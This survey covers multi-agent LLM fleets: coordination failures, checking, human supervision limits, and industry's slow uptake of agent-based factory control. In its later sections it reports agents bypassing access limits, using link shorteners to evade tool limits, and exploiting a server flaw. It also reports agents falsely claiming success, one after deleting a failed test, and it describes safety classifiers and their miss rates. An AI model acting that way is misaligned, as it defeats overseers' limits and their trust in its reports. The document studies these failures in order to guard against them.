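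| Organization | Failure rate | Relative to a single agent | Factor estimated from transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peer | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Central | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The larger factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts. Even so, it is puzzling that independent agents have the highest factor, since they never communicate, the study recorded no coordination failures among them, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Once the equation included the other measures, the factor had no detectable effect on success.

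Counts of specific mistakes are better evidence that checking helps. Agents failed to use a fact they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in peer teams and 8.3% in central ones. Misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what were rare in central (1.8%) and peer teams (3.2%), but much more common in hybrid teams (12.4%).

### How much checking a fleet needs

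Banu offers a simple model of how errors accumulate. Suppose *n* agents each do a different part of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and a single error spoils the result. The job succeeds only if every part is correct, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if errors are independent. The probability of failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*

The team is at most *n* times as likely to fail as a single agent doing one part, which fails with probability *p*.

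Now suppose an orchestrator checks each part and catches a share *d* of the errors. An error survives with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the same reasoning gives:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ ≤ *np*(1 − *d*)

Checking thus reduces the maximum factor from *n* to *n*(1 − *d*). When errors are rare, the actual factors are close to these limits. Banu's example has three coding agents that each make an error 10% of the time. Extending it to thirty agents shows how much harder the checker's job becomes:

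| Agents | Failure rate without checking | If the checker catches 50% of errors | If it catches 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 1% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 9% |

A checker that catches a share of 1 − 1/*n* of errors is enough to make a team of *n* agents no more likely to fail than one agent doing one part. That share is 67% with three agents, 97% with thirty and 99.9% with a thousand. Simon's watchmaker Tempus had the same problem, since even a small chance of interruption at each step becomes a near certainty over a thousand steps.

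The model suits a program whose parts must all work, but not a search in which one correct answer is enough, because extra agents make such a search more likely to succeed. It also assumes that the checker catches the same share of errors however many agents there are. A real orchestrator with thirty results to read may check each one less carefully, and if it runs the same model as the workers, it may miss the same errors they do.

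Banu notes that Kim and colleagues' factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are in the order the model predicts, but warns against using them to estimate *n* or *d*. The figures also can't test the model directly, because Banu treats them as ratios of failure rates, whereas Kim and colleagues' revised paper defines them as a measure of extra work. In addition, the teams had only three workers, so the model's factor can't exceed 3, but both figures do.

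The real failure rates don't fit the model well either. With three agents that each fail 53.4% of the time, it predicts a 90% failure rate for an unchecked team, but independent teams failed 63% of the time, probably because the agents' work overlapped and one agent's mistake didn't always spoil the result. A direct test would insert a known number of errors into the workers' parts, vary the number of workers, and count how many errors reach the final product with and without a checker.

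### Unclear instructions, misaligned agents and missing checks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of failure by studying transcripts. They developed a taxonomy called MAST from 150 transcripts, with human experts who largely agreed on how to classify the failures. The full collection has 1,642 transcripts from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which the project of adding a second currency can illustrate:

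| Group | Kinds of failure it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's specification, repeating steps, losing the history of the conversation | The instructions don't mention old invoices, so an agent converts them too |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | The invoice agent doesn't know whether prices are in dollars or cents, and guesses |
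| Verification | Not checking the result, or checking it badly | A reviewer confirms that the program runs, but not that a customer can pay in euros |

According to *ToMAS* (2026), a later benchmark that draws on MAST, most of the failures come from specification and coordination rather than weaknesses in the underlying model. Better checking can still be one of the most useful remedies, because a check can catch an error whatever caused it. When Cemri and colleagues tried to improve ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, clearer roles raised success by 9.4%, and adding a check against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

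MAST describes failures without showing that teamwork caused them. A single agent can also disobey its instructions or skip a test, and the study has no comparison group of single agents. Its transcripts come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the proportions of the failure types have probably changed.

The kinds of failure also depend on how a team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that keep separate records and work for different people. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, three of MAST's failures, require a shared process, so they don't arise in these teams. But an agent may still delegate work and then fail to use the result.

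*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links specific failures to the way agents were organized, using agents that forecast prediction markets. In one case, agents that criticized each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, but they suggest that peer groups need to protect dissent and that chains of agents need checks between stages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also recommends preserving disagreement and checking evidence.

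### Anthropic's research system

Companies have reported on much larger jobs than the controlled tests covered, but usually without a proper comparison. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search and has other agents search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test.

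One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Like financial analysis, this task splits naturally into independent parts.

The team also did far more work. Constellation Research reports Anthropic's estimate that agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens. A single agent that made four attempts and kept the best might have closed some of the gap. *ToMAS* cites research in which this method often matched or beat teams on an equal budget.

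### How Cursor moved from equal agents to planners

Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, has published the most detailed account of a coding fleet's failures. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) described how hundreds of agents built a web browser from scratch, and Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* gave more detail on each design.

The first fleet was a heterarchy. Agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks, and had to lock the file before changing it. Some held locks for too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents achieved only as much as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

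Lin then replaced the locks with a check that rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Each change was reasonable by itself, but no agent took responsibility for the browser as a whole, and work went on for long periods without progress.

The next fleet was a strict hierarchy. A planner wrote a complete plan, an executor assigned the work, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. Every round took as long as its slowest worker, and agents heading in the wrong direction couldn't correct course until the next round.

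Lin merged the planner and executor into one agent so that plans could change at any time. But that agent had to plan, assign, review and combine everything. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself, or declared the project finished too early.

The final design divided the planning among many agents. A main planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can delegate part of the project to another planner, which can delegate further. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends a report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and departures from the plan, so planners can adjust without watching every worker.

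Cursor also had an integrator that checked and combined all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. This is compatible with the evidence for central checking, because an orchestrator with only three workers can check everything without becoming a bottleneck.

Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar trouble. A single typo could halt the fleet while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a final pass to clean them up. This is possible in software because a later agent can repair a surviving error, whereas Banu's model treats every such error as fatal.

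The fleet ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin later wrote that the browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

### The old and new Cursor fleets compared

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared that fleet with an improved one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, the internet or the tests Cursor would use to grade the result.

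Each fleet ran with four mixes of models. After four hours, the new fleet passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the mix, while the old one ranged from 11% to 77%. The difference was most dramatic with Grok 4.5, where Cursor stopped the old fleet before the end of its second hour:

| With Grok 4.5 | Old fleet, under 2 hours | New fleet, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between agents' changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
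| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate software packages | 54 | 9 |

The old fleet saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but much of that work was probably wasted. Conflicts were accelerating when Cursor stopped the old fleet, and three of its packages did overlapping work on the database's query language. Lin also describes planners that had information about each other and still kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. This is a first-hand report of behavior very like nervousness in a large fleet, though Lin doesn't measure how often it happened.

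Several of Cursor's remedies resemble ones from factory control:

- Only one planner may decide each design question, which gives every decision a single owner.
- Planners record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to its document.
- When two agents' changes conflict, a third agent with no stake in either resolves the conflict.
- When a file gets too big, the system stops accepting changes to it until another agent has split it up.

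The new fleet also used several reviewers that differed in their model or in what they could see. For example, one reviewer might read a worker's whole transcript, and another only the finished code. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, five reviewers that each caught half the errors would together miss one in 32. They would catch about 97%, the rate Banu's model requires for thirty agents. Real reviewers' mistakes overlap, so the actual rate would be lower. Cursor wanted its reviewers to differ so that their mistakes would overlap less.

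The comparison is good evidence that the design of a fleet matters, because both versions had the same models and the same time. It doesn't show which change helped, because Cursor made all the changes at once. It also doesn't compare hierarchy with heterarchy, since both versions had planners and workers. Cursor also ran two models alone but graded them only informally, so it isn't clear how much the fleet improved on a single agent. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work well together.

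Strong planners with cheap workers saved a lot of money. A fleet that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339 and produced work of similar quality. Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite on web research. For all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, and both usually did much worse than a team of only strong models. Perhaps a coding worker can rely on precise instructions and a compiler that rejects many mistakes, whereas a worker searching the web has to judge for itself which information is reliable.

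### Do mixtures of central and peer control do best?

The factory tests of ADACOR and its successor favored mixtures of central and local control, but Kim and colleagues' results don't show a similar advantage. Hybrid teams succeeded 45.2% of the time on average, compared with 46.3% for central teams and 47.7% for peer teams. They also needed 44 turns per task, while the other two needed about 27. Hybrid teams did better than the other teams on crafting and software repairs, but a single agent did even better on both.

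However, a hybrid team uses both central control and peer messages throughout the task, so it always has the overhead of both. ADACOR shifts authority to the machines only after something breaks. Kim and colleagues didn't introduce failures, so their tests couldn't have shown ADACOR's benefit.

Team size is another gap. Most of the teams had three workers. With up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and central teams using Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents:

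turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for a single agent. They conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for its own reasoning. But that conclusion depends on a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, while larger fleets use millions on one question, and on how much the agents communicate. ScaleMAS, whose agents don't message each other directly, kept improving up to 128 agents on one benchmark. Its test with absent agents comes closer to the factory tests with breakdowns, but ScaleMAS is a heterarchy and not a mixture.

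Cursor's experience fits the factory findings better. Lin concluded that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle", because too little leads to conflict and duplicated work, and too much makes the system fragile. The final fleet has a clear chain of command, but each worker makes all the decisions within its own task. This is similar to Blunck and Bendul's recommendation, after their mixtures failed, to grant autonomy over whole groups of related decisions instead of scattered individual ones.

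## How many agents a person can supervise

In most of the factory and LLM tests, a program advised or commanded the agents. A company that runs a fleet also needs a person to set the fleet's goals, answer the agents' questions and judge their work. That person's attention may limit the fleet's size before computing power does.

### The "magic human"

Holonic designs usually gave people one of two roles. In the first, the worker was a resource, much like a machine. Sadik and colleagues paired a worker with a two-armed robot to assemble laptops, and a "worker holon" represented the worker to the rest of the system. One of its agents displayed the next task on a screen, and another tracked the worker's hands with a motion sensor. Picking up a part changed the task's status from "waiting" to "in progress", and a swipe to the right marked it done.

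The second role is to take over when the system can't cope. Trentesaux and Millot (2016) argue in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the "Magic Human"* that engineers deliberately ignore the operator while the system works correctly, then assume that the operator has "magic capabilities" to fix difficult situations. But the operator lacks the information to make a good decision. A diagram from a research project at UPHF, the university in Valenciennes, represents the assumption as perfect observations, decisions and actions.

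Suppose the agents have run the workshop unsupervised for three weeks when they fail to find a plan that meets the due dates, and the system calls the foreman. The foreman sees forty reservations and two late orders, but doesn't know which reservations are about to expire, why the valve covers moved to Thursday, or what the agents have already tried. Finding out might take an hour, and the agents may change their plans again in that time.

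Trentesaux and Millot want designers to define the operator's role from the start, based on what people can and can't do, and to adjust the level of automation to the situation. Paredes-Astudillo, Jimenez Gordillo and colleagues moved toward this in *Human-Machine Cooperation for the Distributed Control of a Hybrid Control Architecture*, which they describe as exploratory research. They simulated a factory with two inspection stations, one run by a person and the other by a computer vision system, and made the person one of the control system's regular decision-makers.

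### Management by exception

Under management by exception, agents make their own decisions until some measure crosses a threshold, and then a superior steps in. Schumann, Lattner and Timm, in *Management-by-Exception*, borrowed the idea from business and tested it in a simulated factory with 100 jobs:

1. **Normal operation.** Each machine's agent chose its next job by its own rule, such as longest job first. The researchers assigned these rules at random.
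2. **Report.** When a job was finished, its agent told a manager agent how long the job had taken from start to finish.
3. **Intervention.** If the average time was too long, the manager ordered every machine to take the shortest job first, which was known to work best in this factory.
4. **Release.** When the average recovered, the machines went back to their own rules.

The average stayed within the limit whether the manager checked it after every job, every third job or every tenth job. In most cases, the manager was in control less than 20% of the time.

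This was an easy case for the manager. Nothing broke down, every operation took exactly as long as planned, and the manager had one number to watch and one remedy that was known to work. A human supervisor is more likely to get problems without a prepared remedy. An average shows that something is wrong but not what, so the supervisor would also need to know what the agent was trying to do, what stopped it, and what it had already tried.

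In this design, a job's time enters the average only when the job is finished, so a job stuck behind a broken machine would never raise the average. A second threshold, on how long unfinished jobs have been waiting, would catch it. But adding triggers and tightening thresholds can produce too many reports. If a supervisor gets 50 reports a day and 48 need no action, the supervisor will probably start to skim them and may miss the two that matter.

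### The fan-out formula

In research on robot supervision, fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* calculates it from how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level and how long each intervention takes.

fan-out = (unattended time / intervention time) + 1

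Suppose an agent can work unattended for 30 minutes and each review takes 3 minutes. While one agent works, the supervisor can review ten others, so one person can supervise 11 agents. If each review takes 10 minutes, one person can supervise only four.

| Unattended time | Intervention time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 |
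| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 |

More autonomy doesn't help if it makes interventions proportionally longer. An agent that works for an hour instead of half an hour may produce twice as much to review, which would leave the fan-out at four. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off.

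Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out, the number of robots a person can keep active at once. Participants directed up to 18 simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a short way ahead. The average for the robots that could plan rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Fan-out therefore depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the agent.

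When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, fan-out, measured as the average number of active robots, fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because each robot needed new instructions sooner. Fan-out would also fall if an LLM agent finished a 30-minute task in 15 minutes, as the last row of the table shows. But the supervisor would get just as much done, because a person who spends 3 minutes on each review completes 20 reviews an hour with either 11 slower agents or six faster ones. Once there are enough agents to keep the supervisor busy, only shortening reviews or requiring fewer of them can increase output.

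### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor responds the moment an agent needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrects it for two kinds of delay. An agent may have to wait because the supervisor is helping another agent, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help.

fan-out = unattended time / (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

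In the example with 3-minute reviews, suppose an agent that needs review typically goes unnoticed for 4 minutes and then waits in a queue for 1 minute. The fan-out then falls from 11 to 4.75, so one person can supervise only four agents.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. They had to redirect the drones as the mission changed, using one of four displays with different amounts of automation. The most automated version used management by exception, in which the drones automatically armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

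Operators not noticing that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of the waiting time in easier sessions and 72% in harder ones. Including all the delays reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise (the fan-out) by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest reduction was with management by exception.

One display also recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones needing attention. Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain, but a dashboard for an agent fleet could plausibly distract its supervisor in the same way.

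Supervisors also need time to remember what an agent was doing before they can help it. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this time separately, because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood a problem. Olsen and Wood's test of robot speed provides indirect evidence. The calculated effort per intervention was about 39% higher in runs where people kept 4.4 robots active than in runs where they kept 1.6 active. Olsen and Wood attribute such increases to monitoring more robots and switching between them.

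Even with these corrections, a supervisor at the full fan-out is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit to the basic formula would reduce 11 agents to seven.

How many agents a person can supervise also depends on how much the person trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. According to the paper's own model, people fall further short of these predictions as the gap between the supervisor's estimate and the robot's ability grows. For example, if an agent can work alone for 30 minutes, a supervisor who checks it every 10 minutes can handle only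 four such agents instead of 11. A supervisor who leaves it alone for an hour may find that it has wasted half of that time.

### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the data on how people supervise LLM agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step toward something like management by exception. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a summary of the research, reports that Claude stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it.

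The longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes, but the median was about 45 seconds. With turns of median length, someone who needs a minute to read each result could supervise fewer than two agents. Many turns are short because the request is small, so the median doesn't show how long the agents could have worked. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more freedom than people give them, the kind of gap that Perkins and colleagues describe.

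Asking for permission at every step turned out to be a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic ran a test in which 1,053 paid participants were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

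An automated classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. But Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

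Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to one decision about a whole task than to the fiftieth decision about a command. However, some users may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because they found a mistake.

At some companies, engineers now mainly direct agents and review their finished work. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. Working this way removes the interruptions, but people still have to review the work. Back-pressure can keep the review backlog from growing, but only by slowing the agents down.

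### Exceptions that agents don't report

Management by exception fails if an agent doesn't report the exception. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described several cases in which Claude should have stopped or asked. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

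Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. The report is a collection of examples, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

A factory agent has fewer opportunities to work around a limit. When a mill breaks, its agent can't make housings some other way, so it reports the fault or stops bidding. An LLM agent that reaches a limit can often find another route to its goal, and it may treat the limit as an obstacle when its owner meant it as a reason to stop.

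An agent may also not know that anything is wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes separate incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to warn anyone that it is attacking a real company.

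A final report can be misleading too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one case, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. If the same rate applied to thirty agents that each finish two changes a day, their supervisor would receive about six seriously misleading reports in a five-day week.

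An agent's own judgment should therefore not be the only trigger for a report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What it costs to supervise more agents

The most direct way to supervise a larger fleet is to hire more people. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's fluid-motion run would have needed 910 supervisors at a fan-out of 11 agents per supervisor, or 2,500 at a fan-out of four. The supervisors would also have to coordinate with each other. If they share one queue, agents wait less because any free supervisor can take the next report, but that supervisor is less likely to know the agent's task. If each supervisor has a fixed group of agents, they know the work better, but one may be overloaded while another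 is idle.

Agents that supervise other agents are much cheaper than human supervisors. An orchestrator can check its workers' results, and a classifier can check individual actions before they run. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also checks tasks when one agent delegates them to another, because a worker can't check whether an instruction from the orchestrator reflects what the user wanted.

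In an early evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a person. Suppose a fleet takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. Reviewing them all at 3 minutes each would take a person about 24 hours. Anthropic avoids this by returning blocked actions to the agent, which looks for a safer approach. The software calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

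That makes the system practical, but it has two weaknesses. The agent is supposed to find a safer approach rather than work around the block, and the October cases show that Claude sometimes works around it. A person called in after the agent has worked alone for hours is also much like the workshop's foreman. When no person is available, the software ends the process, which at least doesn't depend on a "magic human" who can solve any problem on demand.

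If supervising agents resolved nine out of ten problems correctly, an agent that used to need a person every 30 minutes would need one every 300 minutes. With 3-minute interventions, the fan-out would rise from 11 to 101. But the remaining problems would probably be the hardest, and if they took 10 minutes each, the fan-out would be 31. The supervisor might also lose track of the fleet. Cummings and Mitchell note that awareness can decline from boredom when there is little to do.

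Sampling takes less of a person's time but misses most mistakes. A reviewer who reads a random ten of a fleet's sixty daily changes would find only about one in six of the misleading reports. Sampling is better for measuring how often something goes wrong. If 2% of reports are seriously misleading, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Sampling is nearly useless for finding rare disasters. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find its four incidents with real internet access. If each incident had appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 1% would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

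Firm limits on what agents can do require the least attention during a run. They work like invariants, and the agents decide everything else. For example, Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to switch to another mode or run the command personally. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic set a broader limit after the October cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

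The main drawback of a firm limit is that it prevents some useful work. For example, an evaluation without live web access can't show how an agent behaves on live websites. Limits also need maintenance, because someone has to configure every new tool, and a mistake can leave a gap that nobody notices. As with file locks, enforcing limits in software is safer than relying on a prompt.

The best way to control an action probably depends on whether someone can undo it. Firm limits suit actions that are irreversible and rarely necessary, such as publishing private code. A classifier suits risky actions that agents often need, such as deleting files. Sampling is enough when mistakes are small and a later agent can repair them. This leaves people more time to review plans and to check finished work that no program can judge.

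A company can find its own fan-out by experiment. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. For an LLM agent fleet, performance should mean the amount of work that a second person finds correct after a careful check. If the company counted all approved work instead, a tired supervisor who approved everything would appear to have an unlimited fan-out.

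## Why industry did not adopt agent-based control widely

A fleet that people can supervise must also be worth its cost. In DaimlerChrysler's Production 2000+ system, each cylinder head's software agent auctioned its next operation to the machines' agents. The system ran in daily production for five years, but the company never built a second one.

### Why DaimlerChrysler built only one

The system's designers wrote that a technical advantage isn't necessarily an economic one, or at least not one a company can measure.

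Production 2000+ could process nearly any product, but this required an expensive transport system with three parallel conveyors. Carmakers never made more than two or three major product variants on one line at the same time, so much of this flexibility would have gone unused.

DaimlerChrysler also had a cheaper alternative, the gantry loading system, in which a loader on an overhead rail moves parts between machines. It can handle only a few variants, but it raised productivity by a comparable amount without the costly conveyors. Nearly all the manufacturing systems the company installed after the project were of this type.

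*Recent Developments and Future Trends of Industrial Agents* (Leitão and Vrba, 2011) cites a 20% increase in productivity for Production 2000+. A buyer considering another such system would compare it with a gantry system, not with the old line. If a gantry system had achieved an 18% increase, for example, the buyer would have been paying extra for two percentage points and the agents' flexibility.

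The designers warned that their assessment reflected the car industry and that the same system might be worthwhile elsewhere. A supplier that makes thirty variants in small batches would use far more of its flexibility than an engine plant does.

### A break-even for flexibility

The designers' main point was that flexibility has a definite cost now and only a potential benefit later. Suppose a gantry line costs $20 million and a flexible line with the same output costs $26 million. If the company later introduces a part that the gantry line can't make, rebuilding that line will cost $15 million, while the flexible line will need only $3 million of new tools. Flexibility then costs $6 million for certain and saves $12 million if the change happens. With *p* as the probability of the change, flexibility is worth buying if:

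*p* × 12 > 6

The change therefore has to be more likely than not. It also has to come soon, because a company that expects a 10% annual return values later savings less:

| When the change comes | Value today of saving $12 million | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $12.0 million | 50% |
| After 3 years | $9.0 million | 67% |
| After 5 years | $7.5 million | 81% |
| After 8 years | $5.6 million | Over 100% |

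In this example, a change that is eight years away can't justify the flexible line even if it is certain to happen.

A manager can get a price for conveyors but has to guess *p*. Research helped little with the rest of the calculation, because the builders of holonic systems seldom compared them with conventional ones. Production 2000+ stopped when its type of cylinder head went out of production. A flexible line should have been most useful at that point, so DaimlerChrysler apparently never got the main benefit it had paid for.

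### No guarantee of what the agents would do together

Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial controllers, had trouble selling agent-based control even where the equipment was already flexible. *Holonic and Agent-Based Control* (Hall, Staron and Vrba, 2005) describes the company's experience with two projects.

The first was a mill in Melbourne that rolled hot steel into rods and cooled them in a series of water boxes. Each recipe specified which boxes to use, usually only some of them. If one of those was broken, the operators didn't run the recipe, even if other boxes could have done the job. Rockwell gave every box an agent that tracked the box's water flow, assessed its condition and bid for part of the cooling. A central simulation of the steel's temperature checked the bids and asked for new ones until it found a combination that worked.

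The agents did very well in tests, but they only recommended set-ups to the operator and never controlled the mill, because a mistake could have injured people or damaged equipment. Letting them control it would have required testing every recipe with every possible subset of boxes. With ten boxes there are 1,023 subsets, so a mill with forty recipes would need about 41,000 tests.

The second project was a cooling system for US Navy ships that had to keep working after a missile strike. Conventional software would have required an engineer to program a response to every combination of failures in advance. Rockwell wanted agents to work out the response themselves, and needed three attempts to design them:

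1. **One agent finds the route.** It knew the state of every valve and calculated where the water should go. This worked, but the whole system depended on that agent.
2. **Several agents share the calculation.** No single failure could stop them, but they exchanged so many messages that finding a route could take a very long time.
3. **Each valve follows a few rules.** The engineers asked what a valve needs to know at a minimum to decide whether to open or close. They gave every valve the same short set of rules, and did the same for the chillers and the equipment that needed cooling.

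The third version was the simplest and could be expanded by adding copies of the same agents. Rockwell demonstrated it on a land-based scale model, with reasoning distributed among 23 controllers.

Hall and colleagues knew of no formal method for turning a system's requirements into rules for its agents, or for predicting the whole system's behavior from those rules. They relied on simulation, and building the simulation took at least as much work as building the control system. Engineers who use agents therefore still have to test combinations of failures, even though they don't have to program a response to each one. Once built, an accurate simulation can cover many combinations with little effort, but buyers can't easily judge whether a simulation is accurate.

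### Old equipment, missing skills and incomplete standards

Most factories already have control systems that work. These typically run on programmable logic controllers, small, sturdy computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off within strict time limits. Leitão and Vrba think the industry's dependence on these controllers has slowed the adoption of agents. They recommend leaving the existing programs in place and adding a layer of agents on top. For example, the controller still stops a drill in time, while an agent decides which part the drill should work on next.

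Rockwell took a similar approach and kept the real-time control in ladder logic, a programming language that most of its customers' technicians knew, so they could do routine maintenance without learning about agents. But changing the agents' behavior required an engineer who understood how simple local rules combine, and Hall and colleagues point out that engineers mostly learn to write programs that run from start to finish on one computer. A manufacturer that expects to use its control system for more than ten years has to be able to find such an engineer throughout that time.

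Standards would have reduced that risk by letting a buyer replace one supplier with another. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) did produce standards for how agents communicate. Rockwell used them but wrote the message content in its own language, so another company's agent could have received a message without understanding the job it described. Leitão and Karnouskos, in *A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance*, also say that FIPA's standards leave out many factory requirements.

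*Industrial adoption of agent-based technologies* (Marik and McFarlane, 2005) describes industrial applications as rare and usually limited in function, and attributes this to factors such as the initial investment and the need to comply with standards. *Agent-based distributed manufacturing control* (Leitão, 2009) puts more weight on the technology. It lists problems with the concept, such as the unfamiliar way of thinking and the difficulty of connecting agents to tens or hundreds of physical devices, and problems with development, where engineers lacked formal design methods and robust software platforms.

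These obstacles reinforced each other. Hall and colleagues report that designers of control systems want proven technology from several reliable suppliers. Leitao, in *Multi-agent Systems in Industry*, found little enthusiasm among suppliers or factories. Suppliers had little reason to invest without customers, and the technology couldn't meet customers' conditions until more suppliers offered it.

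### What agent specialists thought was wrong

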